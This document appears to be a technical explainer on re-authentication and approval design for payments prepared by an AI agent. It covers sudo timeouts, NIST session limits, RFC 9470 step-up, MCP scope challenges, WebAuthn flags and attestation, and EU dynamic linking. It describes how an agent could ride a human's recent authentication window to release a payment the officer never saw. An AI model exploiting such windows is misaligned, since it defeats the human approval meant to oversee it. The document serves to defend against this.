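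Suppose the officer's agent runs on a rented server in a data centre. The officer logs in from the office, and minutes later the same session sends requests from a hosting company's network. A stolen cookie would produce the same pattern. In the closest published test, Freeman and colleagues simulated an attacker using a simple script to log in from a hosting provider with the correct password. Their model caught 99% of these logins while flagging 1% of legitimate ones. A score that works this well against scripts will probably flag a legitimate agent too.

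Exempting the hosting company's network would stop the false alarms, but anyone can rent a server there. Letting the score adapt has the same flaw. If the agent's logins grew to 80% of the officer's history and the hosting network made up 1% of all logins, the network's ratio would fall from 10 to 0.0125. A thief with the officer's password and a server at the same company would then look like the officer.

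The bank should instead give the agent its own credential and keep its history separate from the officer's. The bank can then compare the agent's current activity with its past activity, such as its working hours, the functions it calls and the number of payments it prepares. A deviation is not always an attack. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* describes an automated service that starts failing to log in on a regular schedule because someone changed its configuration.

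An agent that works inside the officer's own browser causes the opposite problem. Its network and device match the officer's, so a session in which it pays a forged invoice could still get a risk score of 0.003. The bank can add a check when the score is high, but it should keep the check on a new payee even when the score is low.

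## Setting how long a check stays valid and enforcing it

Once the officer has passed a check, the bank has to decide how long it counts. If it counts for only one operation, the officer is prompted again for every protected operation. If it counts for 15 minutes, anything else that can use the session can also perform protected operations during that time. Many systems accept that risk and allow a window after a successful check, during which further sensitive operations don't require a new one. The best-documented example is the window used by sudo, a command on Linux and similar systems that "sudo mode" is named after.

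### How sudo remembers a password

Sudo lets a permitted user run a command with another account's rights, usually those of root, the account that can change anything on the machine. The user first types their own password. According to the Sudo manual, the program then records the successful check and, by default, runs further commands for the next five minutes without asking again. The manual for the version in Debian 11, an older Linux system, gives a default of 15 minutes.

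A separate manual page for Sudo lists what the record contains:

- the ID of the user whose password sudo checked;
- the terminal (the text window where the user types commands) and the ID of the login session running in it;
- the time when that session started;
- a time stamp.

When the user runs another command, sudo looks for a record that matches the user and terminal. If the time stamp is less than five minutes old, sudo skips the password and sets the time stamp to the current time, which restarts the five-minute window. Someone who types a password at 10:00 and runs sudo commands at 10:04, 10:08 and 10:12 gets no further prompt, and the window stays open until 10:17. The record doesn't store when the user last typed the password, so after a renewal sudo cannot determine how long ago that was.

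For years, the usual command for testing whether sudo still needed a password also restarted its timer, as Sudo (2022), a post from the project's developers, explains. Some people had put such a test into their command prompt, so displaying the prompt could extend the time before sudo asked for a password again. Version 1.9.12 added an option, `-N`, that leaves the timer alone. Websites can make the same mistake if they count a page's automatic background refreshes as use.

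An administrator can change both the length of the window and what it covers:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `timestamp_timeout=5` | Asks again after five minutes without a sudo command (default) |
| `timestamp_timeout=0` | Asks every time |
| `timestamp_timeout=-1` | Does not ask again until the machine restarts |
| `timestamp_type=tty` | Keeps a separate window for each terminal (default) |
| `timestamp_type=ppid` | Keeps a separate window for each parent process, usually the shell that starts the commands |
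| `timestamp_type=global` | Shares one window among all of the user's sessions |

Users can also end the validity period early. According to the sudo manual, `sudo -k` clears the record for the current terminal, and `sudo -K` clears all of the user's records. Neither needs a password, so a script can run them at logout. Adding `-k` in front of a command makes sudo ignore the saved record for that command and ask for the password.

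Sudo's developers added the session ID and start time to the record to stop a new session from using one left by an old session on the same terminal. Some desktop systems let ordinary users change the clock, and setting it back would have kept a check valid for longer, so sudo now uses a clock that never runs backwards if the system has one. A website can avoid the same problems by keeping the record on the server, using the server's clock, tying the record to one session and deleting it at logout.

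A timeout does not help if the approved command itself opens lasting access. A user who runs `sudo sh` gets a root shell that stays open after the five-minute window ends, and sudo's policy does not apply to commands typed into it. Administrators can make sudo intercept those commands and, with a further option, ask for a password once the record is too old. Both options are off by default, and some programs do not work properly under interception. The bank has a similar problem if the officer passes a check to create an access token that lasts for months.

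### GitHub's two hours and NIST's limits

GitHub's sudo mode uses a much longer window. After a successful check, the user can perform sensitive actions for two hours, and each one resets the timer. An account owner who authenticates to create an access token at 9:00, edits a webhook at 10:30 and invites a new member at 12:00 does not have to authenticate again, and the window stays open until 14:00. In *How to exit "sudo" mode?*, an old thread on GitHub's forum, the user sos4nt asked how to end the window manually and was told there was no way to do so. GitHub's current page on sudo mode does not mention one either.

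The NIST guidelines limit the login session itself, so the user is logged out when time runs out. They use two timers, one for inactivity and one for the session's overall length. Session activity must reset the inactivity timer, and a successful re-authentication must reset both. The session must end when either timer runs out. This fixes the weakness in sudo's record, because activity alone cannot extend a session past the overall limit.

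The wording of the limits matters to anyone who has to comply with them. In Temoshok and colleagues, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation:

| Assurance level | Overall limit | Inactivity limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shall exist; should be at most 30 days | Optional |
| 2 | Shall exist; should be at most 24 hours | Should be at most 1 hour |
| 3 | Shall be at most 12 hours | Should be at most 15 minutes |

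The only time limit that a service must meet is the 12 hours at level 3, although the guidelines' summary table puts the limits for all three levels under the heading "recommended". At level 2, a user who has been inactive for too long may continue with just a password or a biometric, as long as the overall limit has not passed. Level 3 requires the full login again.

An AI agent's routine calls can defeat the inactivity limit. The officer's agent makes a call every few minutes, so if the bank counts those calls as activity, a 15-minute limit will hardly ever take effect, even if the officer went home at noon. Temoshok and colleagues define inactivity as a lack of activity from the subscriber, the person who owns the account, so the agent's calls should not count. The bank can exclude them only if it can distinguish them from the officer's, which is another reason to give the agent its own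 credential.

The NIST limits also don't cover how long a check before a payment should stay valid. A bank could meet every limit for level 3 and still let the officer release payments until the evening using only a 9 a.m. login. It needs a separate, shorter window for sensitive operations.

### What a window costs

A longer window means fewer prompts but gives someone else more time to use it. We can calculate this trade-off for operations that arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per hour. Let T be the length of the window in hours.

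A fixed window starts when the user passes the check, and later operations do not extend it. It stays open for T hours. After it closes, the next operation arrives after 1/λ hours on average and causes a new prompt. Each cycle therefore lasts T + 1/λ hours on average and contains one prompt:

prompts per hour = 1 / (T + 1/λ) = λ / (1 + λT)

share of time open = T / (T + 1/λ) = λT / (1 + λT)

A renewing window, like sudo's, starts again with each operation. An operation causes a prompt only if there was no other operation in the previous T hours. With random arrivals, the probability of such a gap is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718:

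prompts per hour = λe^(−λT)

share of time open = 1 − e^(−λT)

Suppose the officer's account performs four protected operations an hour. A five-minute window is 1/12 of an hour, so λT is 1/3. A fixed window then gives 4 / (1 + 1/3) = 3 prompts an hour and is open 25% of the time. The table adds a 15-minute window and one as long as GitHub's:

| Window | Prompts per hour, fixed | Time open, fixed | Prompts per hour, renewing | Time open, renewing |
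|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.0 | 25% | 2.9 | 28% |
| 15 minutes | 2.0 | 50% | 1.5 | 63% |
| 2 hours | 0.4 | 89% | 0.001 | 99.97% |

If operations occur at random times, the share that goes through without a prompt equals the share of time that the window is open. For example, if a fixed 15-minute window lets half of the operations through without a prompt, it is also open half of the time. Changing the window's length or type therefore cannot reduce prompts without keeping the window open for more of the time. Fewer prompts do have some security value, since people pay less attention to a prompt they see too often.

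A fixed 15-minute window always closes after 15 minutes, while a renewing one stays open for (e^(λT) − 1)/λ hours on average, or about 26 minutes in this example. A renewing two-hour window stays open for an average of 745 hours, or 31 days, if work continues uninterrupted. People stop working long before that, but an agent may keep going.

People also tend to work in bursts, so windows are more useful than the formulas suggest. A person who runs six commands in three minutes and none for the rest of the hour sees one prompt. A fixed five-minute window is open for 8% of that hour and a renewing one for 13%. If the same six commands came at random times, a fixed window would require four prompts an hour and be open 33% of the time. The officer can benefit from this by approving the day's payments in one sitting.

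The share of time the window is open is a good measure of the risk from a passer-by, who reaches the unlocked computer at a random moment. It understates the risk from malware, which can wait for the window to open. With four operations an hour, malware that finds the window closed waits only 15 minutes on average before the officer opens it again, and shortening the window from 15 minutes to five does not change that wait.

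### Who else can use the window

Sudo's record shows that someone entered the right password at this terminal and that the last sudo command there ran less than five minutes ago, but it does not identify the person or program sending the next command.

An administrator who types a password for sudo into a terminal and then starts a coding agent there may have given the agent root access too. If the agent runs a sudo command every few minutes, it keeps the password-free window open. This is sudo's documented behavior. Whether the agent shares the window depends on how it starts its commands. If it opens its own terminal, sudo keeps a separate record for that terminal. If there is no terminal, sudo keeps the record by parent process. Under the `global` setting, however, all programs running as that user share one window.

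Suppose the officer approves a €960 payment with a security key at 10:00, and the bank treats that check as valid for 15 minutes. At 10:06 the agent submits the €4,800 payment to the new supplier. The bank accepts it without prompting the officer, who has never seen the payment.

Giving the agent a separate account is the most reliable remedy. On a Linux machine, sudo then keeps separate authentication records for the agent, so the agent can't run commands on the strength of a password the administrator recently entered. The administrator can list the few commands that the agent may run as root. Listing forbidden commands does not work because, according to sudo's manual, a user can copy a forbidden command to a new name. The bank could let the agent's account prepare payments but not release them.

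A separate account is not possible when the agent works inside the officer's own browser. The bank can then drop the window and require a new check for every sensitive operation. Sudo's developers say many organisations use it this way. With four operations an hour at random times, removing a fixed five-minute window adds only one prompt an hour and cuts the share of time the window is open from 25% to zero.

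Even then, the officer may be expecting a prompt for something else and answer one that the agent triggered. Each operation that is hard to undo therefore needs its own check, and the approval must be valid only for that operation.

### Requesting a fresh login from another service

A program like sudo checks the password and controls the operation on the same machine. Online, different services often do these jobs. The bank's payment service may rely on a separate login server, and it receives only the access token that the agent presents. RFC 9470, an internet standard by Bertocci and Campbell, lets the payment service specify what kind of login it needs.

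In the following exchange, the names and times are invented, and each message shows only the lines that matter here. At 10:01 the agent submits the €4,800 payment with token A, which dates from the officer's 9 a.m. login:

```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN_A
```

The payment service finds that the login was too weak and too long ago for a payment to a new supplier. It refuses:

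```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  error_description="This payment needs a new passkey login",
  acr_values="bank-passkey", max_age="120"
```

`acr_values` lists the acceptable kinds of login in order of preference. Each kind is identified by an "authentication context class reference" (ACR), a label that the payment service and the login server have agreed on. `max_age` is the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last responded to a login prompt, so a silent renewal does not restart the count.

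The agent's software copies both values into a new request and opens it in the officer's browser:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code&client_id=invoice-agent
  &scope=payments&acr_values=bank-passkey&max_age=120
```

The login server asks the officer for the passkey, and the officer uses it at 10:02:00. The agent's software then receives token B. Decoded, it contains these values among others:

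```
{
  "sub": "finance-officer",
  "scope": "payments",
  "acr": "bank-passkey",
  "auth_time": 1796378520,
  "iat": 1796378523,
  "exp": 1796378823
}
```

The times are in seconds since the start of 1970. The officer logged in at `auth_time`, the login server issued the token three seconds later at `iat`, and the token expires five minutes after that at `exp`. If the payment service cannot read the token, it can send the token to the login server, which returns the same information.

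The agent now repeats its payment request with token B. Before it releases the money, the payment service should check that:

1. the token is genuine, meant for this service, still valid, and has the right scope;
2. `acr` is one of the labels that it accepts for this operation;
3. the current time minus `auth_time` is no more than 120 seconds.

If the request arrives at 10:02:10, the login is 10 seconds old and the payment can go ahead. If it arrives at 10:05, the service has to refuse it, even though the token is valid for another two minutes.

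`max_age` sets a fixed window. Applications can often renew an access token without involving the user, but Bertocci and Campbell point out that renewal does not change `auth_time`, so an agent cannot make an old login look recent by renewing its token. A service that mistakenly checks `iat` instead of `auth_time` loses this protection, because every renewed token has a new issue time.

The window may also cover more than one service. If the officer used the same passkey at 10:01 to log in to the accounting system through the same login server, that login may already satisfy the bank's 120 seconds, and the officer may see no prompt for the payment. A very small `max_age`, such as the five seconds in one of the standard's examples, reduces this overlap, but on a slow connection the login could be too old by the time the repeated request arrives.

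### What can go wrong with the exchange

The login server may ignore the request. OpenID Connect, the login standard that RFC 9470 builds on, allows a server to treat `acr_values` as a preference and log the user in by some other method. RFC 9470 recommends, but does not require, that the server treat the value as necessary and return an error if it cannot meet it. NIST describes a related case, in which the login server still has a live session for the user and issues a new statement of identity without asking the user for anything. NIST makes the relying party responsible for deciding whether the login was good enough. The payment service should therefore refuse any token in which `acr` or `auth_time` is missing, wrong or too old, however new the token is.

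A correct refusal can start a login loop. If the login server cannot offer a passkey login and keeps returning tokens from a password login, the payment service refuses each one and the agent's software sends the officer back to log in. The standard's recommended error, `unmet_authentication_requirements`, is meant to stop this at the login server, but not every login server will return it, so the agent's software should also give up after one or two attempts. Some users can never meet a requirement, for instance because they do not own the right device, and they need an explanation or another way to proceed.

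Old tokens remain valid after a step-up. In the example, the agent has token A from 9:00 and token B from 10:02. Bertocci and Campbell expect applications to keep both in some cases, using the weaker one for routine requests and the stronger one where the service requires it. This is safe only if the payment service evaluates each request by the token sent with it. A service that marks the account as "recently checked" would accept token A for the next payment, even from a thief who had copied it.

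Token B also has a weakness, because it is not tied to a specific payment. For two minutes after the login, it would release any payment the agent submits, or any one payment if the service accepts the token only once.

Refusals can also reveal which accounts are worth phishing, if the payment service demands a stronger login from some users than from others and an attacker can see the refusals. Checking that the token is valid first hides the requirements from anyone without a valid token. Bertocci and Campbell also warn that a malicious service could use refusals to show people login prompts. An agent that connects to many outside services is more exposed to this.

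### When "step-up" only means more permissions

AI agents often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A tool provider runs an MCP server, and the agent's application contains an MCP client. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 28, 2026 version, describes a "Step-Up Authorization Flow", which deals with permissions and, despite its name, does not require a new login.

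If the client calls a tool with a token that lacks the necessary scope (a named permission, such as writing files), the server refuses with status 403 and the error `insufficient_scope`, and lists the scopes the operation needs. The client then asks the login server for a token that covers both these scopes and the ones it requested before, and repeats the original request. The client should limit its retries.

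The two kinds of refusal look much alike but ask for different things:

| | MCP scope challenge | RFC 9470 challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Status and error | 403, `insufficient_scope` | 401, `insufficient_user_authentication` |
| What the service asks for | More permissions | A stronger or more recent login |
| Fields in the refusal | `scope` | `acr_values`, `max_age` |
| Does the user have to log in again? | Not necessarily | Yes, unless an earlier login already qualifies |

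In the MCP flow, the login server interacts with the user only "if necessary". If the officer is still logged in there, the server might show a page with an "Allow" button, or nothing at all because the officer agreed to the same scope last week. Either way, the new token can carry more permissions without new evidence that the officer is present.

WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), a blog post, argues that this leaves a gap. MCP's list of supported standards does not include RFC 9470, and MCP's authorization rules do not define `max_age`, `acr_values` or `auth_time`. An MCP server therefore has no standard way to tell a client that the user's login is too old for the operation. WorkOS sells login software, but its description matches the specification. The post also points out that a client that responds to a stale login by requesting more scope gives the agent more power when nobody may be watching.

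Long-running agents widen the gap. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the July version of MCP clarified how clients should handle permissions during long-running tasks. They should keep the scopes they requested earlier when they ask for more, and they can request refresh tokens, which let them get new access tokens without the user. Both changes are sensible for keeping a task going, but an agent that received permission to pay at 10 a.m. may still have it the next morning, when the officer's last login is a day old.

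Even requests for additional permission do not work in every client. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reported in February that it offered no way to grant a missing scope during a session. The user had to log out completely and consent again. This single report covers one version of one program, but it suggests that a server cannot rely on every client to handle a refusal properly.

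A company that writes both the MCP client and the server can add the RFC 9470 exchange between them. For clients it did not write, WorkOS recommends an MCP feature that pauses a tool call and sends the user to a web page outside the client. The bank could show the payment on that page and require a new passkey login. It must also check that the person who opens the page is the one whose agent made the request, because anyone can forward a link. MCP does not allow servers to use this feature in place of its normal authorization, so the agent would still need a valid token with the right scope before the bank asked the officer to confirm the payment.

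## Choosing an authenticator: touch, PIN and biometrics

The label `bank-passkey` in the last example could refer to a tap on a USB key, a fingerprint on a laptop, or a passkey in a password manager. All of them produce a valid signature, but some are better evidence than others that the officer was there. The bank has to examine the passkey's response to tell them apart.

Browsers use passkeys and security keys through WebAuthn, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. The third version, *Web Authentication* (2026), became final in August 2026. It calls the authenticator's signed reply an assertion.

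### From challenge to signature

Suppose the bank wants the officer's signature before it releases the €4,800. The exchange has six steps:

1. The bank's server generates a random challenge and sends it to the payment page. Temoshok and colleagues require at least 64 bits, and W3C's sample code uses 256.
2. A script on the page passes the challenge to the browser and names the domain whose passkey it wants.
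3. The browser writes the challenge into a short text, the client data, and adds the origin, which is the address of the site that made the request.
4. The browser reduces the client data to a 32-byte digest with the hash function SHA-256 and sends the digest and the domain to the authenticator.
5. The authenticator finds its key for that domain and waits for the user to touch or unlock it.
6. The authenticator signs the digest together with some data of its own, and the browser returns everything to the bank.

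With invented values, the client data looks like this:

```
{
  "type": "webauthn.get",
  "challenge": "nX2vQ0c7...",
  "origin": "https://pay.bank.example",
  "crossOrigin": false
}
```

The authenticator's own contribution, the authenticator data, is normally 37 bytes long:

| Part | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Domain hash | 32 bytes | SHA-256 digest of the domain that the key belongs to |
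| Flags | 1 byte | Whether the user was present and verified, and whether the key can have copies |
| Counter | 4 bytes | A number that rises with each signature, or stays at zero |

With ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end, the signature is:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

The server then has to check that:

- `type` is `webauthn.get`, so that nobody can pass off a signature from a registration as a login;
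- the challenge is the one it issued for this request;
- the origin is one of the bank's own addresses;
- the domain hash matches the bank's domain;
- the flags show what the bank requires;
- the signature fits the public key that it stored for the officer;
- the counter has risen since the last signature, unless both values are zero.

A counter that has not risen may mean that someone has copied the key, that the authenticator malfunctioned, or that the server processed two replies in the wrong order. W3C therefore treats it as a warning sign and leaves the response to the service.

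The browser refuses to use the bank's passkey on a look-alike site, and the origin provides a second defense. Both protections depend on a trustworthy browser, because the authenticator signs a digest of the client data without seeing the data itself. WebAuthn lets a bank publish a list of other domains that may use its passkeys, which is convenient if it has several national sites. Each domain on that list needs the same protection as the main one.

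The signed data doesn't include a timestamp. The bank knows only that the signature is newer than the challenge, so the signature's maximum age depends on how long the bank accepts a challenge. If challenges expire after two minutes, a valid signature is at most two minutes old when it arrives.

### What presence and verification prove

A test of user presence requires a simple physical interaction with the authenticator, typically a touch, and returns yes or no. It proves that someone operated the device, but not whether that person was the officer, a colleague or a cleaner.

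Security keys and phones that connect to a computer use a second standard, the Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP). The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind it, says a device can provide evidence of user interaction through a built-in mechanism for obtaining a "user gesture". Some devices have no button for this. According to the blog self issued, the latest version, CTAP 2.3, clarifies the rules for smart cards and contactless cards whose only gesture is powering on, which happens when someone puts the card in a reader or holds it against one. A card left in the reader all day provides weaker evidence than a button press for each payment. Temoshok and colleagues accept reinsertion as a sign of intent only if the user does it for every request.

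User verification means that the authenticator checks a PIN, password or biometric to distinguish individual users before it uses the key. The check happens inside the authenticator, so the bank never receives the PIN or the fingerprint.

Touch and PIN checks stop different attackers. A colleague who picks up the officer's security key can touch it but does not know the PIN. Malware may capture the PIN, because CTAP lets the computer collect it on behalf of the security key, and Temoshok and colleagues warn that a computer used this way must be free of software that records keystrokes. But malware cannot press a button on a separate device. A PIN or fingerprint is better evidence of who approved the operation, while a touch is better evidence that a human was present.

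NIST requires a PIN to have at least four characters and recommends six. Ten wrong entries in a row must disable the authenticator. Ten guesses give an attacker a 0.1% chance of finding a random four-digit PIN and a 0.001% chance of finding a random six-digit one. People don't choose PINs at random, so an attacker's real chances are higher, and NIST recommends refusing common PINs such as 123456.

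For biometrics, NIST tolerates one false match in 10,000 attempts and up to 50 consecutive failures, with a delay of at least 30 seconds before each attempt after the fifth. If the attempts were independent, a stranger who used all 50 would get in with a probability of:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

This figure is only rough, because repeated attempts with the same finger are not independent. It also leaves out forged fingerprints, which the false match rate does not measure. So at the limits, a fingerprint is no stronger than a good PIN against a stranger who has the device. Its advantage is that nobody can learn it by watching the officer type, and keylogging malware cannot record it.

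A biometric cannot replace the PIN altogether. Sensors sometimes reject the right person, and NIST requires services to offer an alternative that is not biometric. On many devices that alternative is the PIN, so anyone who knows it can authenticate without the user's fingerprint.

Face recognition can also match a phone owner's face while the owner is doing something else, so Temoshok and colleagues require an explicit action, such as tapping a button, before a face match counts as a response to a request.

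### Reading the flags

The flags take up a single byte, usually written in hexadecimal. Four of its bits matter here:

| Value | Name | Meaning if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0x01 | User present (UP) | Someone passed the presence test |
| 0x04 | User verified (UV) | Someone passed the PIN or biometric check |
| 0x08 | Backup eligible (BE) | The authenticator may back up the key or copy it to other devices |
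| 0x10 | Backup state (BS) | The key currently has a backup |

The byte is the sum of the bits that are 1, so a server can decode it by subtraction:

| Byte | Sum | What the authenticator reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0x01 | 1 | Presence only, on a key that stays on one device |
| 0x05 | 4 + 1 | Presence and verification, on a key that stays on one device |
| 0x1D | 16 + 8 + 4 + 1 | Presence and verification, on a passkey with a backup |

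The backup eligibility (BE) bit never changes during a passkey's life, but the backup state (BS) bit can. If a passkey's flags byte changes from 0x0D to 0x1D, the passkey was backed up between the two responses. The server should reject 0x11 because it marks a passkey as backed up but not eligible for backup.

A server should test each bit separately instead of comparing the whole byte, because an authenticator that attaches extra data also sets the 0x80 bit. It then reports presence and verification as 0x85 instead of 0x05.

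### Requesting verification and checking that it happened

Every WebAuthn assertion requires presence, but the relying party chooses whether to require verification as well. For a key that stays on one device, the three settings work like this:

| Setting | What happens | Flags the bank may receive |
|---|---|---|
| `required` | The authenticator verifies the user, or the browser returns an error | 0x05 |
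| `preferred` | The authenticator verifies the user if it can, and the login continues either way | 0x05 or 0x01 |
| `discouraged` | The bank asks for no verification, to save the user time | Usually 0x01 |

The default is `preferred`, so a developer who leaves the setting out may get only a touch from some users.

Setting `required` is not enough, because the signed data includes only the UV bit, which records whether the user was verified, and not the setting itself. The script that makes the request runs in the user's browser, where malware or the person at the keyboard can change `required` to `discouraged`. If the bank then accepts any valid signature without checking the UV bit, a colleague who has the officer's security key can approve the payment with a touch and no PIN.

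The server must refuse the payment if the user verification (UV) bit is 0. Temoshok and colleagues similarly count a login as single-factor if its flag shows no PIN or biometric check. A team can test the refusal with the virtual authenticators that WebAuthn specifies for automated browser tests. The tester sets one to report an unverified user, requests a signature with user verification set to `discouraged`, and sends the result to a test server. The test server, which requires verification, should refuse it.

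A security key can also start reporting user verification after months of touch-only use. If the officer registered the key without a PIN, a thief who takes it could set one and then pass verification. W3C therefore forbids the server to count the UV bit as an extra factor the first time it appears. The server should ask for another proof of equal strength before it starts to rely on the bit.

### What a verified signature leaves open

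Even when every check passes, the bank does not know which person approved the operation. A laptop may accept the fingerprints of several family members, and an assistant may know the PIN. W3C writes that verification does not give the relying party a "concrete identification of the user". Two verified signatures from one passkey show that the same user made both, but the standard counts everyone who shares an authenticator as one user.

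The bank also learns only that a local check succeeded, not whether the officer used a finger or the PIN, how many attempts it took, or who enrolled which finger.

A signature also doesn't show that the user was at the computer. NIST lets a wireless authenticator work from up to 240 metres away, a limit based on the longest expected range of Bluetooth. This limit stops an attacker in another country from connecting to the officer's phone, but the officer may be in another room when the prompt appears.

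The most serious gap for payments is that the authenticator does not show the officer the payment. It receives only a domain and a digest. Its prompt can show which site requested the signature and for which account, but not the amount. W3C therefore claims too much when it describes an assertion as consent to "a specific transaction, such as logging in, or completing a purchase", because the standard itself defines consent as including reading and understanding the prompt. The bank can put a digest of the payment in the challenge, which ties the signature to that payment but still does not display it.

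### Attestation

The flags are only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. W3C describes authenticators ranging from one inside the browser, which deserves no more trust than the browser does, to a separate device with high-security hardware. Both send assertions in the same format, so the bank cannot tell from an assertion alone which kind produced it.

Attestation provides this information when the officer registers the key. The authenticator generates a key pair for the bank and returns the public key with an identifier for its make and model. If it supports attestation, it also signs this data with an attestation key, which the manufacturer typically installs at the factory. The bank checks the signature and compares the manufacturer's certificate with those it trusts. It can get trusted certificates from sources such as the FIDO Metadata Service, which publishes information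 about authenticators.

Without that signature, the bank cannot verify the model identifier. Some authenticators use "self attestation", in which they sign with the new key itself, so the bank gets no evidence of where the key came from.

Although attestation takes place only once, it supports every later approval through a chain of reasoning:

1. The attestation shows that this key originated in a certain model of authenticator.
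2. That model never lets a key leave its hardware.
3. It signs only after someone touches it.
4. A valid signature with this key therefore means that someone touched the device.

The conclusion depends on every link, so a hardware flaw or the theft of an attestation key, which devices of the same model often share, would invalidate it. The bank needs a way to stop accepting a model even after it has registered thousands of its devices.

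Attestation is easier for employers than for consumer services. An employer can buy one authenticator model for everyone and refuse all others, while a consumer bank has to work with whatever its customers own. Temoshok and colleagues recommend attestation for the US government's internal systems, but say that services for the general public should not reject authenticators for lacking it.

### Synced passkeys and software authenticators

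A synced passkey can reach another device through a cloud account, a direct transfer or a manual export. W3C distinguishes the authenticator that created a passkey from the one that currently manages it. An attestation describes only the first, so it may not describe the software or device that produces a later signature.

With a synced passkey, the bank's check partly depends on an account the bank doesn't control. Someone who gets into the officer's passkey provider account may be able to load the passkey onto their own phone and pass verification with their own fingerprint. NIST requires two-factor protection for such accounts and encryption of the stored keys, but it still bars synced passkeys from level 3 because their keys can be exported.

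WebAuthn also permits software-only authenticators, including ones that keep the keys on a server. A well-made password manager sets the user verification (UV) bit only after it has checked a PIN or fingerprint. Another program with access to the same key could set both the user presence (UP) and UV bits when nobody was there, and the signature would still be valid. It could also report a copied key as one that stays on a single device. Without attestation, a flags value of 0x05 or 0x1D therefore shows only that some software reported that a user was present and verified.

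Synced passkeys are still a reasonable choice, because they resist phishing as other passkeys do and losing a phone does not mean losing the passkey. But a valid response from one is good evidence that someone or something with access to the officer's passkey responded to the bank's real site, and weaker evidence that a person did.

### Comparing the options

The table compares the main choices for a new check. The level is the highest that NIST's guidelines allow, and the last column assumes the software runs on the computer where the officer works.

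| Authenticator | Resists phishing? | Shows presence? | Shows verification? | NIST level | Could software on the computer supply the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | No | No | No, only knowledge of the password | 1 | Yes |
| One-time code | No | Weakly | Only if the code generator needs a PIN or biometric | 1 alone, 2 with a password | Yes, if it can read the codes |
| Push approval on a phone | No | Yes, at the phone | Only if the app asks for a PIN or biometric | 1 alone, 2 with a password | Not if the phone is out of its reach |
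| Synced passkey | Yes | As reported by the software | As reported by the software | 2 | Possibly, if the passkey is on the computer |
| Device-bound passkey in the computer | Yes | Yes, if the hardware enforces it | Yes, by PIN or biometric | 3 | It cannot copy the key, but may be able to answer a PIN prompt |
| Separate security key with a PIN | Yes | Yes, by touch | Yes | 3 | No, though it may record the PIN |

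Some of these ratings have conditions. NIST requires services to let password managers fill in passwords, so a service that follows the guidelines cannot treat a password as evidence that the user is present. Codes sent by text message are a "restricted" method, which a service may use only if it also offers another method, and codes sent by email do not qualify. A push approval qualifies only if the user transfers a code from one device to the other, because people approve "Yes or no?" requests without checking them. Level 3 requires tested cryptographic hardware and an explicit response to every request.

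The difference between the last two rows matters most when a software agent works alongside the user. A passkey in the laptop's security chip is as hard to copy as one on a security key, but its PIN prompt uses the laptop's screen and keyboard, which the agent may be able to control. A fingerprint reader reduces that risk, provided the laptop does not offer the PIN as an alternative.

### A choice for the €4,800 payment

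The best choice for the officer's company is a separate security key with a button and a PIN. A one-time code can be phished, and an agent with access to the officer's messages might read it first. A synced passkey would resist phishing, but the bank could not rule out that software on the officer's computer had produced the signature.

The company should buy keys of a model that the bank accepts and give the officer two, so that a lost key does not immediately turn into a recovery case. The bank should then apply these rules:

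1. When the officer registers a key, ask for attestation, accept only approved models, and refuse any key with the BE bit at 1.
2. Issue a new challenge for each payment to a new supplier and let it expire after two minutes.
3. Set verification to `required`, and check on the server that UP and UV are 1 and BE is 0.
4. Accept each challenge only once.

At 10:01 the agent submits the payment, and the bank's page prompts for the key. The officer types the PIN and touches the button, and the bank receives a signature with the flags 0x05. Because the bank checked the key's attestation at registration, it can conclude that someone with the officer's key and PIN touched the key within the last two minutes. A colleague with both could have done this, but neither the agent nor a thief with a copied cookie could have.

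The officer can still use a synced passkey for the 9 a.m. login, which gives access to invoices and draft payments. The officer needs the security key only to send money to a new account.

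## Tying the approval to one exact transaction

The officer's signature over a random challenge would be valid for any payment. It reaches the bank separately from the payment, so software that can replace the payment gets the replacement approved. Dynamic linking prevents this by making an approval valid only for the amount and payee the person saw.

### The European rule

The best-known definition is Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation on strong customer authentication. Each strong authentication has to produce an "authentication code", and for a remote electronic payment four conditions apply:

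- the bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee;
- the code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to;
- the code that the bank accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee;
- any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The bank may accept each code only once. It must also prevent anyone from forging a code or working out a new one from an old one.

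The preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) allows the code to be a one-time password, a digital signature or another cryptographic proof, so it need not be a number that someone types. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has added that the payer's device does not have to compute the code. A bank could therefore generate a random code on its own server, store it with the payment, and send it to the customer with the amount and payee. The link between code and payment would exist only in the bank's database. A signature over the payment is better evidence, because an auditor with the public key can check later what the customer's device signed.

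When a payer approves several payments at once, the rule requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees, but not to the amount each payee receives. Suppose the officer approves €4,800 for one supplier and €960 for another. Swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the payees, so a code that covered only those would stay valid while the second supplier received €3,840 too much. A builder should link the code to every line of the batch.

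A question to the EBA raised the industry's concern that a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. Hashing solves the technical problem, since the digest of a thousand lines is as short as the digest of one, but the officer approving the batch would still have to read every line to know what the approval covers.

### The replacement rules

The European Union is about to replace the law behind this regulation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that the final vote is listed for 14 December.

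Banks will have time to adapt, because the regulation enters into force on the twentieth day after its publication and most of it applies 21 months later, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. If it were published in January 2027, most of it would apply from October or November 2028.

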